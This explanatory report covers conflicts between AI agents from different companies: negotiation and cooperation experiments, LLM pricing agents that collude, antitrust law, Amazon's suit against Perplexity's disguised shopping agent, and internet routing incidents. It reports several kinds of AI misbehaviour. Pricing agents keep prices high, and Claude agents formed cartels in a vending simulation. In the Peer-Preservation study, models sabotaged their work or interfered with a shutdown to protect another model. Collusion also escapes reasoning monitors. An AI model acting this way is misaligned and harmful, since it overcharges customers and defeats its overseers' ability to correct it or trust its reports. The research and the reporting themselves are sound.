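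Without any added mechanism, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Playing repeatedly against the same partner raised this share to 59%. Showing players their partners' past behaviour raised it only to between 23% and 32%, depending on how much history they saw. The share reached 70% when players could delegate their decision to a mediator, and 80% when they could make binding contracts.

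The contracts worked by changing the payoffs. If the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating yields 2 whatever the other player does. The models proposed the contracts and voted on them, but the game collected the payments automatically. Two companies would need a court or a payment intermediary to do this. The figure for repeated play is encouraging for companies that deal with each other regularly, because repeated play needs no outside enforcement.

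Models from different developers also manage ordinary bargaining. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agree a quantity and a price as buyer and seller. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. (Older models found it harder. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that most of them closed deals more often within one developer's family than across families.)

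The split of the joint gain depended heavily on which model each side used. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the buyer took 79% of the gain. When they swapped roles, the buyer took 61%. The instructions about the cost of delay mattered even more. Across all pairings, buyers took 81% when they were the more patient side and 46% when the seller was. A company could therefore lose a good deal of money in a negotiation that looks successful, and find out only by comparing many such deals.

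### Negotiation, a mediator or a fixed procedure

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, April 2026) compares three ways of settling the same conflict between two agents. The researchers, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, simulated a local power grid with two diesel generators and two batteries. One agent's task was to keep costs down by running the generators and drawing on the batteries. The other's task was to keep reserves for an emergency by saving the diesel and charging the batteries. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

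In the first method, the agents negotiated directly. In the second, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The third replaced the mediator with a formula that took a weighted average of the two proposals in each round. An agent's weight was the distance between its opening demand and the last compromise, divided by the distance between its current demand and that compromise.

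Suppose two agents open at 0 and 10, so the first compromise is 5. The first agent then moves to 2.5 while the second stays at 10. The first agent has halved its distance to the compromise, so its position gets double weight, and the next compromise is (2 × 2.5 + 10) / 3, which is still 5. A plain average would have raised the compromise to 6.25, which is worse for the agent that conceded.

The researchers ran each method 20 times and scored the results from 0, the worst outcome for an agent, to 1, the best.

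| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On average, both agents did better with direct negotiation than with the fixed procedure, but the results varied more between runs and the agents shared the sacrifices less evenly. By contrast, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that structured protocols gave better results than open-ended conversation.

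Poudel and colleagues followed one run of each method in detail. Direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure reached its limit of ten without agreement, because the reserve agent kept shrinking its concessions rather than let the batteries discharge. The procedure then imposed its last compromise. One run of each method is too few to judge typical speed, but this one shows the main advantage of a fixed procedure, which is that it produces an answer even when an agent refuses to compromise. On a power grid, that may matter more than slightly better average results.

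The agents also had good reason to compromise. The laboratory warned the cost agent in its instructions that it would be left out in future if the agents failed to agree within ten rounds. The laboratory could make that threat because it controlled both sides.

### When agents can settle it themselves

Agents seem able to settle a conflict on their own when they can divide what is in dispute and both would be better off with a deal. Prices and battery levels, for example, are easy to divide. Even then, an operator should limit what its agent may concede, because an agent that always reaches a deal may be accepting bad ones.

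Three agents told to use different programming languages for the same project cannot all succeed. When only one task can succeed, the people who set the tasks have to choose between them, because an agent has no authority to give up its principal's goal. People at the same company can ask their manager, but people at different companies need an adjudicator or a contract that specifies who prevails. An agent can help most by recognising the conflict early and stopping. Even the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they recognised the conflict and stopped.

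Setting a rule in advance works well when a conflict recurs and the companies care more about having a rule than about which rule it is. A good example is the order in which agents lock records. If an agent could gain by breaking the rule, the shared system has to enforce it.

Someone also has to be able to pause the agents' work before anyone decides which side is right. The owner of the shared system is the obvious candidate because it can suspend every agent involved, but its competitors will trust it to do so only if none of the agents is its own.

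## Agents of different companies that collude

Because collusion usually pays the companies whose agents take part, the case has to come from a customer who overpaid, from someone monitoring the market, or from a regulator, and none of them can see inside the agents. The companies themselves may not know about the collusion, since all they see is an agent earning good margins. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face also cooperated against the rules, on their message board, but they all belonged to one developer, which could shut them down.)

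### How two agents can keep a price high without talking

Suppose two online shops sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and each has an agent that resets its price every day. The agents see each other's prices but exchange no messages. Each day 1,000 people consider the two products, and some buy neither. The profits below follow from a demand formula that Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 and many later experiments have copied. The competitive and collusive prices come from *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), which calculates them from the same formula.

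| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| Collusion | $1.93 | $1.93 | $337 | $337 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.93 | $412 | $200 |

At the competitive price, neither agent can earn more by changing only its own price. The collusive price is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

Undercutting B earns A an extra $75 on the first day. If B responds by dropping to the competitive price and A has to follow, each shop earns $114 a day less than it did under collusion, so a single day of price war costs A more than it gained. An agent that has learned this, by trial and error or from the price history, will keep its price unchanged.

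The threat of a price war deters an agent only if it gives enough weight to future profit. Even a price war that never ends won't deter an agent that values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 40 cents today. Extra sellers weaken the threat because an undercutter takes customers from all of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) applies the same formula to four sellers. Each would earn about $80 a day under competition, $200 under collusion and $340 by undercutting to $1.50, so the threshold rises to about 54 cents.

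### From learning programs to language models

Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that use Q-learning, a method of estimating by trial and error how much each price will earn. Pairs of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Lee notes that researchers still dispute the cause, because programs that stop experimenting too early can produce similar prices. The rise in margins at German petrol stations is harder to explain without collusion, because in two-station markets it appeared only when both stations had adopted pricing software.

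Unlike language models, Q-learning programs need long training, which limits their use in real shops. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds at a time. According to Garra, they ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not undermine profitability, and the second that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but were significantly higher with the first.

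The researchers then rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes to itself with worries about a price war, and restarted from that point. Prices rose, which is good evidence that the notes influenced them.

### When the sellers use rival developers' models

Lee ran the most direct test of collusion between agents from different developers. Four sellers used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in eleven combinations. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The agents could not communicate. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations. Its second column gives the share of a monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured.

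| Models used by the four sellers | Share of extra profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
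| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Buying agents from different developers does not guarantee competition, since Gemini and Claude agents colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves. The market with one agent from each developer came close to competitive prices. In most runs, the GPT agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, so their low profits are not evidence of competition. Most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets are too uncertain to rely on individually. Lee also used each developer's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

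Punishment played a smaller part than theory suggests. Gemini sellers opened every run at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then barely changed them. After that, when a competitor had just undercut them, Gemini sellers responded with a price cut only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%, so an investigator looking for price wars would find few.

The sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that followed, so a court that blamed the price leader would be blaming the company that gained less. When Gemini shared the market with DeepSeek, it charged six cents more on average and captured 59% of the extra profit, compared with DeepSeek's 87%.

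Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found collusion easier to disrupt. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents instructed to think long-term priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one of them had short-term instructions, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. The markup was 36% with three sellers but only 3% with five. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents colluded strongly in a market with four sellers, so a regulator cannot count on a particular number of competitors to prevent collusion. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near-monopoly to competitive, depending on how the agents were set up, so operators' choices matter too.

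Agents that can talk to each other may form cartels. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

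### Whether a ban or a penalty stops it

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with outside enforcement. Pairs of agents chose how much of two products to supply, and could collude by taking one product each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The three mixed pairs colluded about as much as the three same-model pairs.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without any rule and in 44% of those with a ban in the agents' instructions, not a reliable improvement. The rate fell to 5.6% when a separate program watched public market data and imposed warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension. But the program looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so part of the drop may come from agents learning to avoid those patterns. Total profits fell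 by 16%, which reflects the fines as well as any increase in competition.

Garra found a similar ranking with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, though with only seven runs per condition. Under the more collusive instructions, the average price was $1.73. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to $1.58. Deductions from profit that grew with past overcharging lowered it to $1.51, close to the competitive price of $1.47. The agents did not know the formula for the deductions and saw only their reduced profits.

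In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and lowered their profits. Fines from a "warden" agent only reduced the price from $1.67 to $1.64, so penalties evidently have to be well designed as well as enforced.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion only if its probability times its size at least equals the gain from colluding. In the two-shop example, each shop gains $114 a day. If an enforcer catches one day of collusion in ten, the penalty for that day must be at least $1,140.

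### Models that protect other models

Many companies would like to use one AI model to monitor another. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would act against another model when its task required it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models sometimes protected the other model instead, without being asked to, for example by introducing errors into their work or interfering with a shutdown. The effect was stronger when the other model had a record of cooperating.

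Critics object that the study attributes human motives to models that are imitating humans. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios, in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, that models learn from human data and humans tend to protect one another. Yujin Potter, one of the study's researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome and does not claim a motive. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, partly supports the critics. The four models it tested protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they protected another model, which makes a special loyalty among AI models unlikely.

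A false report from an AI monitor matters more to the company relying on it than the monitor's motive. The study is a good reason to check a monitor's verdicts against market data, though it does not show collusion between sellers, since the protected model gave nothing in return.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibit companies from agreeing on prices. *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance* (Donoho, 2025) quotes the American judge Richard Posner on the limit of the US rule: "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not." A company may keep its price high because it expects competitors to do the same and fears the consequences if they don't. The agents in the two-shop example do this. A practical reason for the rule is that every shop watches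 its competitors' prices, and a court can hardly order it to stop.

Collusion is easy to judge when people make the agreement and software carries it out. According to the National Law Review, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed with competitors to coordinate prices through an algorithm and paid a $20,000 fine in 2015.

Unlawful collusion is harder to establish when competitors share a software supplier. The US Justice Department alleged that landlords gave confidential data to RealPage, whose software then recommended rents to them. Hovenkamp points out in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that supplying data to a shared tool is an information exchange, which is often lawful, and not yet an agreement on prices. According to Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing*, the department conceded that landlords usually rejected the recommendations for new leases. In *Gibson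 v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no violation where competing Las Vegas hotels had separately licensed the same pricing software.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage makes it clearer to companies which uses of pricing software are risky. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* interprets the danger as the combination of three things: competitors' non-public data, a feedback loop while the software runs, and features that limit price cuts. Two separate agents that read public prices may involve none of these.

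Renters' suits against RealPage and dozens of landlords ended in settlements of about $360 million. A federal judge in Tennessee gave the settlements final approval about four years after the first renters sued, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The trial in a separate suit by the District of Columbia, which was set for 29 March 2027, has been delayed, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

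States have begun to regulate pricing software. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anti-competitive agreement and from coercing others into following the algorithm's prices. New York's law on rented housing goes further, but a federal court has blocked part of it on constitutional grounds (PYMNTS, *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate*, 2026).

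EU law reaches somewhat further because Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a shared booking system in Lithuania had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part if it knew of the message and did not object. With AI agents, the dispute would be over whether a company "knows" of a message that only its agent has read. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that a company cannot escape liability because an algorithm set its prices, but whoever alleges collusion must still show that the companies coordinated.

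### Purchasing agents that agree a price cap

Buyers can collude too. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) considers a purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The ban on price-fixing also covers powerful buyers who conspire to push prices down (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2021).

If the agents negotiated the cap in messages, an investigator would have a written record of an offer and an acceptance, but no person who intended the agreement. A court would have to decide whether the agent's acceptance counts as the company's, much as in the server purchase. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, US consumer-protection law already holds companies liable for what their autonomous agents do. A competition court could reason the same way, but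 under a different statute.

PYMNTS expects a second dispute, between the operator and the AI developer, over who should have prevented the agreement. The developer can argue that the operator's instructions matter, because they affected GPT-4's prices in the experiments. The operator can reply that training matters, because Anthropic's training produced the vending cartels and a change to that training removed them.

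### Investigators, records and remedies

A marketplace can act fastest because it sees every seller's prices, and its terms can let it suspend agents before anyone has proved an agreement to collude. Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces watch for synchronised price moves, require operators to share their monitoring data, and automatically suspend the agents involved. False alarms are likely, because a rise in wholesale costs also moves everyone's prices together. A marketplace that earns a commission on sales may also have little incentive to bring prices down.

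Competition authorities can compel companies to produce records, and so can private plaintiffs once a court allows their case to proceed. Both would need the following from each company.

| Record | Main holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes, with times | Operator or marketplace | Whether agents moved together or punished cuts |
| The agent's instructions | Operator | Whether a person asked for coordination |
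| Data the agent received | Operator | Whether it saw competitors' confidential information |
| Messages to other agents | Operator or marketplace | Whether there was an explicit agreement |
| Notes and reasoning | Operator or developer | Why the agent held its price |
| The exact model version | Developer | How the agent behaves when investigators change one input |

Agents' reasoning may reveal little about whether they are colluding. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, and concludes that monitoring their reasoning cannot detect the collusion. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini agents mentioned collusion in more than a fifth of their notes, but the GPT agents, which charged the highest prices in their own market, almost never did.

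Investigators can avoid relying on the agents' explanations by measuring regret, the profit a seller gave up by not choosing a better price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites two studies that audit collusion this way. In the two-shop example, an agent that stays at $1.93 gives up $75 a day. If it stays there for months, either it prices badly or it is relying on its competitor to pass up extra profit too. The calculation requires a good estimate of demand. With the saved model version, investigators can run a stronger test by rerunning the agent with different notes, as Fish and colleagues did.

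Damages should grow with the overcharge. In an economic model that Garra cites, fixed fines leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages tied to the overcharge lower it. Every seller that profited should be liable, including those that only followed the others. To prevent further collusion, a court could restrict the competitor data that agents receive, which fits Keppo and colleagues' results better than ordering a new instruction for the agents. These remedies all require a legal violation. If two agents have only read each other's public prices, customers in the US probably have no claim for damages, and the practical remedy is whatever the marketplace's terms allow.

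## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent

Amazon's conditions of use forbid AI agents that the company has not authorised. In November 2025 it asked a federal court in California to keep an agent built by Perplexity, an AI search company, out of its store. Perplexity openly acknowledged building the agent, so there was no need to identify the developer. The companies disagreed about whether the customer or Amazon decides if an agent may access the customer's account.

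### How the agent shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to compare products on Amazon and place an order, which it does inside the customer's Amazon account. The appeals court, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), said that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's computer, although Perplexity's servers direct the shopping.

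Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Comet instead identified itself as Google's Chrome, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, so the agent's orders looked to Amazon much like a person's.

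### The year before the lawsuit

Most of the early history comes from Amazon's complaint, so it is one side's account. According to Retail Insight Network, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using its agents in the store, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products.

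When Amazon repeated this, a Perplexity executive allegedly replied that Comet was not "agentic", although the company advertised it as agentic. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that, Amazon says, was designed to get around the barrier. The timing supports Amazon's claim, but proving why Perplexity released the update would require its internal records. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and also sent formal demands to stop.

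Perplexity responded in a blog post quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*: "Bullying is when large corporations use legal threats and intimidation to block innovation". Amazon sued on 4 November and asked the court to stop Comet from making purchases in its store.

### Whether the customer's permission is enough

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking that also lets victims sue, and on a similar California law. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that, under the federal act, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. For a claim like this, Amazon must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 in a year.

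Amazon argues that only the owner of a computer system can authorise access to it. A customer may want the agent to use their account, but the accounts are on Amazon's servers and Amazon has refused the agent access. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon compares Perplexity to any other intruder and describes its trespass as one that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

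A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was a good precedent for this. The court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box. That person needs permission from both the friend and the bank.

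Amazon also gave practical reasons for its refusal. It alleged that the agent sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm. It also complained that the agent interfered with Amazon's personalised recommendations and cost money to detect and block.

In its brief of 1 April 2026, summarised in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), Perplexity argued that an agent sent to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting with a browser. On this view the customer is the one shopping, and Amazon has no more say over the customer's choice of assistant than over the choice of browser. Perplexity also says that passwords stay on the customer's computer. That answers only part of Amazon's security complaint, because Perplexity does receive screenshots of logged-in accounts, which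 can contain names, addresses and past orders.

Outside groups took sides mostly according to how they use the web. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information from websites (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF objected that Amazon was using computer-crime law against tools that can steer shoppers to its competitors. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, supported Amazon.

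The safe-deposit comparison is harder for Perplexity to answer than the references to lockpicks, because customers can pass on only the rights they have, and Amazon's customers have agreed to terms that exclude unauthorised agents. But breaking a shop's terms is ordinarily a matter for contract law. If it were treated as hacking, any website could change its terms to make it an offence for visitors to use particular software.

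### The rulings so far

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues in the federal district court for northern California |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants a preliminary injunction against Perplexity |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit pauses the injunction during the appeal |
| 11 June | Three appeals judges hear the case |
| 4 August | They overturn the injunction and return the case to the district court |
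| 18 August | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit leaves the August ruling in place |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. To get one, Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that an order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. On this view, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the platform's ban can prevail even if the user has given the agent permission.

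The order barred Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of Amazon's site or creating accounts for them, and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. The Ninth Circuit then paused the order, so it never took effect.

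Chesney briefly addressed the public interest, holding that the public benefits from preventing unauthorised access to computers. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, called this circular, because access is unauthorised when the platform forbids it, and the court then says the public has an interest in preventing whatever the platform forbids. The criticism is fair, though the post concedes that platforms have real interests to protect.

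The appeals judges disagreed with Chesney on a more basic point, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, probably "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The California claim failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges also found Amazon had shown little harm, and that Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

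The judges found no access by Perplexity, so they did not have to decide whether a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal. The ruling therefore does not establish a customer's right to choose an agent. It is also provisional, because the judges were predicting the outcome of a trial from the evidence available so far.

The reasoning fits software that runs in the customer's browser and waits for orders better than it fits other agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges left room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. If a customer told an agent to buy coffee whenever the price dropped, and the agent placed the order at night from its developer's data centre, Amazon would receive the same order, but it would be much harder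 to say that the customer had visited the store. Power Ventures lost in 2016 after its own computers had connected to Facebook's. Developers now have a legal reason to run shopping agents on the customer's device, whether or not that makes the agents safer.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has amended its complaint, which now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation would matter most if Amazon showed that those servers had been contacting it directly, because the August ruling assumed that the customer's computer did that. In early December 2026, the case was back before the district court, no further ruling had been reported, and no order kept Comet out of Amazon's store.

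### What a court can settle

Amazon says Perplexity got past its barrier in less than a day. The court took four months to grant an injunction, and the appeals court took five more to overturn it. Thirteen months after Amazon sued, the case has not gone to trial. These delays are tolerable here because an unwanted shopping agent does little damage in a year.

The case must also have been expensive. Both companies have argued the injunction in two courts, and at least nine outside organisations have joined briefs, all over what should happen before the trial. According to eWeek, the injunction threatened many millions of dollars invested in Comet. A small developer that received the same letters from Amazon would probably have given in, whether or not the law was on its side.

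In return, the parties get a public, reasoned decision that others can rely on. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the federal hacking law applies to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's reading of that law binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California and Amazon's home state of Washington. Appeals courts elsewhere may disagree, and California's own courts have final authority on the meaning of the California law. A court can also force Perplexity to hand over records from its servers, and Amazon has no other reliable way to see them.

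The judges ruled narrowly. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that they said they did not intend to create a new legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. They also did not rule on who pays when the Assistant buys the wrong thing. The ruling does not directly support the argument a developer might make that, if the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon, the customer also made the mistake.

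The ruling means only that Perplexity is probably not hacking when its agent tries to shop on Amazon. It does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, so the two companies would still have to negotiate how an agent identifies itself, what it may do with account data, whether it shows the customer Amazon's advertisements, and who pays whom.

### Whether Amazon can shut out competitors

Amazon could still block shopping agents after losing the appeal. Less than seven weeks later, on 20 September, it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that shops for its users. This is the closest parallel in 2026 to the Perplexity case, though Amazon used a technical block instead of a lawsuit. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said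 at launch that Muse cannot see passwords.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has shopping agents of its own, whereas most restaurants don't run a delivery app. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that Amazon's search bar has answered queries through an assistant called Alexa for Shopping since May, and its "Buy For Me" feature lets customers shop across other brands inside Amazon's app. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) found, Amazon had also blocked the software that ChatGPT uses to look up live information for its users. It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's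 shopping AI agent* (2026).

Advertising gives Amazon another motive. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars if agents did the browsing, since targeted advertisements don't work unless people see them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that when Amazon sued, Perplexity told customers that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

Amazon's security concerns may be genuine and also suit its commercial interests. If security were its only concern, Amazon would probably set conditions, such as identification and a ban on storing passwords, and admit any agent that met them. It did tell Perplexity that agents must act transparently. But it also refused Perplexity's products before Comet's release, and it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. Amazon seems to want to decide which agents may shop in its store, not just how they behave there.

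The hacking law is a poor test of whether Amazon should have that power, because it covers whether access was authorised, not why the owner refused it. A court applying competition law would have to consider Amazon's share of online shopping and how the refusal affects competing agents. Amazon would still start with an advantage, because American law generally lets companies choose whom to deal with, except in special cases such as telephone networks.

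Developers have good reason to disguise their agents. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and as long as Amazon can refuse it outright, its developer gains nothing by identifying it. Perplexity might well accept identification in return for guaranteed access, but Amazon has little reason to offer that while it can block agents on its own, and no court has yet ordered it to.

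## How network operators handle internet routing incidents

The internet's routing system consists of tens of thousands of independent networks that exchange information about where to send traffic. Nobody owns this system, whereas Amazon can block an agent because it owns the store. When false information from one network diverts another's traffic, engineers usually stop the damage within hours, without going to court and often without deciding who was at fault.

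### How networks exchange routes

Internet providers, cloud companies and universities each run a network with its own number. Neighbouring networks exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces a block of addresses that it can reach. Its neighbour adds its own number to the route and passes it on, so distant networks receive both the block and the path to it. For a long time, most operators accepted their neighbours' routes on trust.

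Engineers write the size of an address block as a slash followed by the number of fixed bits. An ordinary (IPv4) internet address has 32 bits. A /22 block fixes the first 22 and leaves 10 free, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses. Each extra fixed bit halves the block, so a /24 has 256 addresses and a /25 has 128.

A router follows the route for the smallest announced block that contains an address, whoever announced it. This rule lets a company send most of its traffic by one route and part of it by another. But any network that accepts a false announcement for a small block will follow it over the genuine announcement for a larger one. Networks compare paths only when the blocks are the same size, and then they tend to prefer the shorter path.

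In a hijack, a network announces someone else's addresses without permission. The Internet Society's *Beyond Their Intended Scope* quotes the standard definition of a leak, "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". For example, a small company that buys service from two large providers might pass one provider's routes to the other and end up carrying traffic between them.

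### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 24 February 2008

Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube over a video it considered offensive, according to NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), a presentation to North American network operators. Pakistan Telecom set up a route inside its own network that discarded traffic for YouTube's addresses. That would have affected only Pakistan, but the company also announced the route to PCCW Global, which connected it to the rest of the internet.

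The times below come from RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*. RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also keeps a public archive of route announcements.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, the 256 addresses that include YouTube's website. PCCW passes this on |
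| 18:49 | The false route reaches its widest spread |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as separate /25 blocks |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears an extra time in its routes, which makes the path longer, so more networks prefer YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes, and the hijack ends |

YouTube took 80 minutes to respond to a false route that had spread in two minutes. It first announced the same /24 block as the false route, which could only split the traffic because each network chose between the two announcements. YouTube then announced two /25 blocks, which should have taken precedence everywhere, but many networks ignore blocks that small. In RIPE NCC's archive, 105 observing networks had a route for the /24, but only 21 had one for the /25 that contained YouTube's website.

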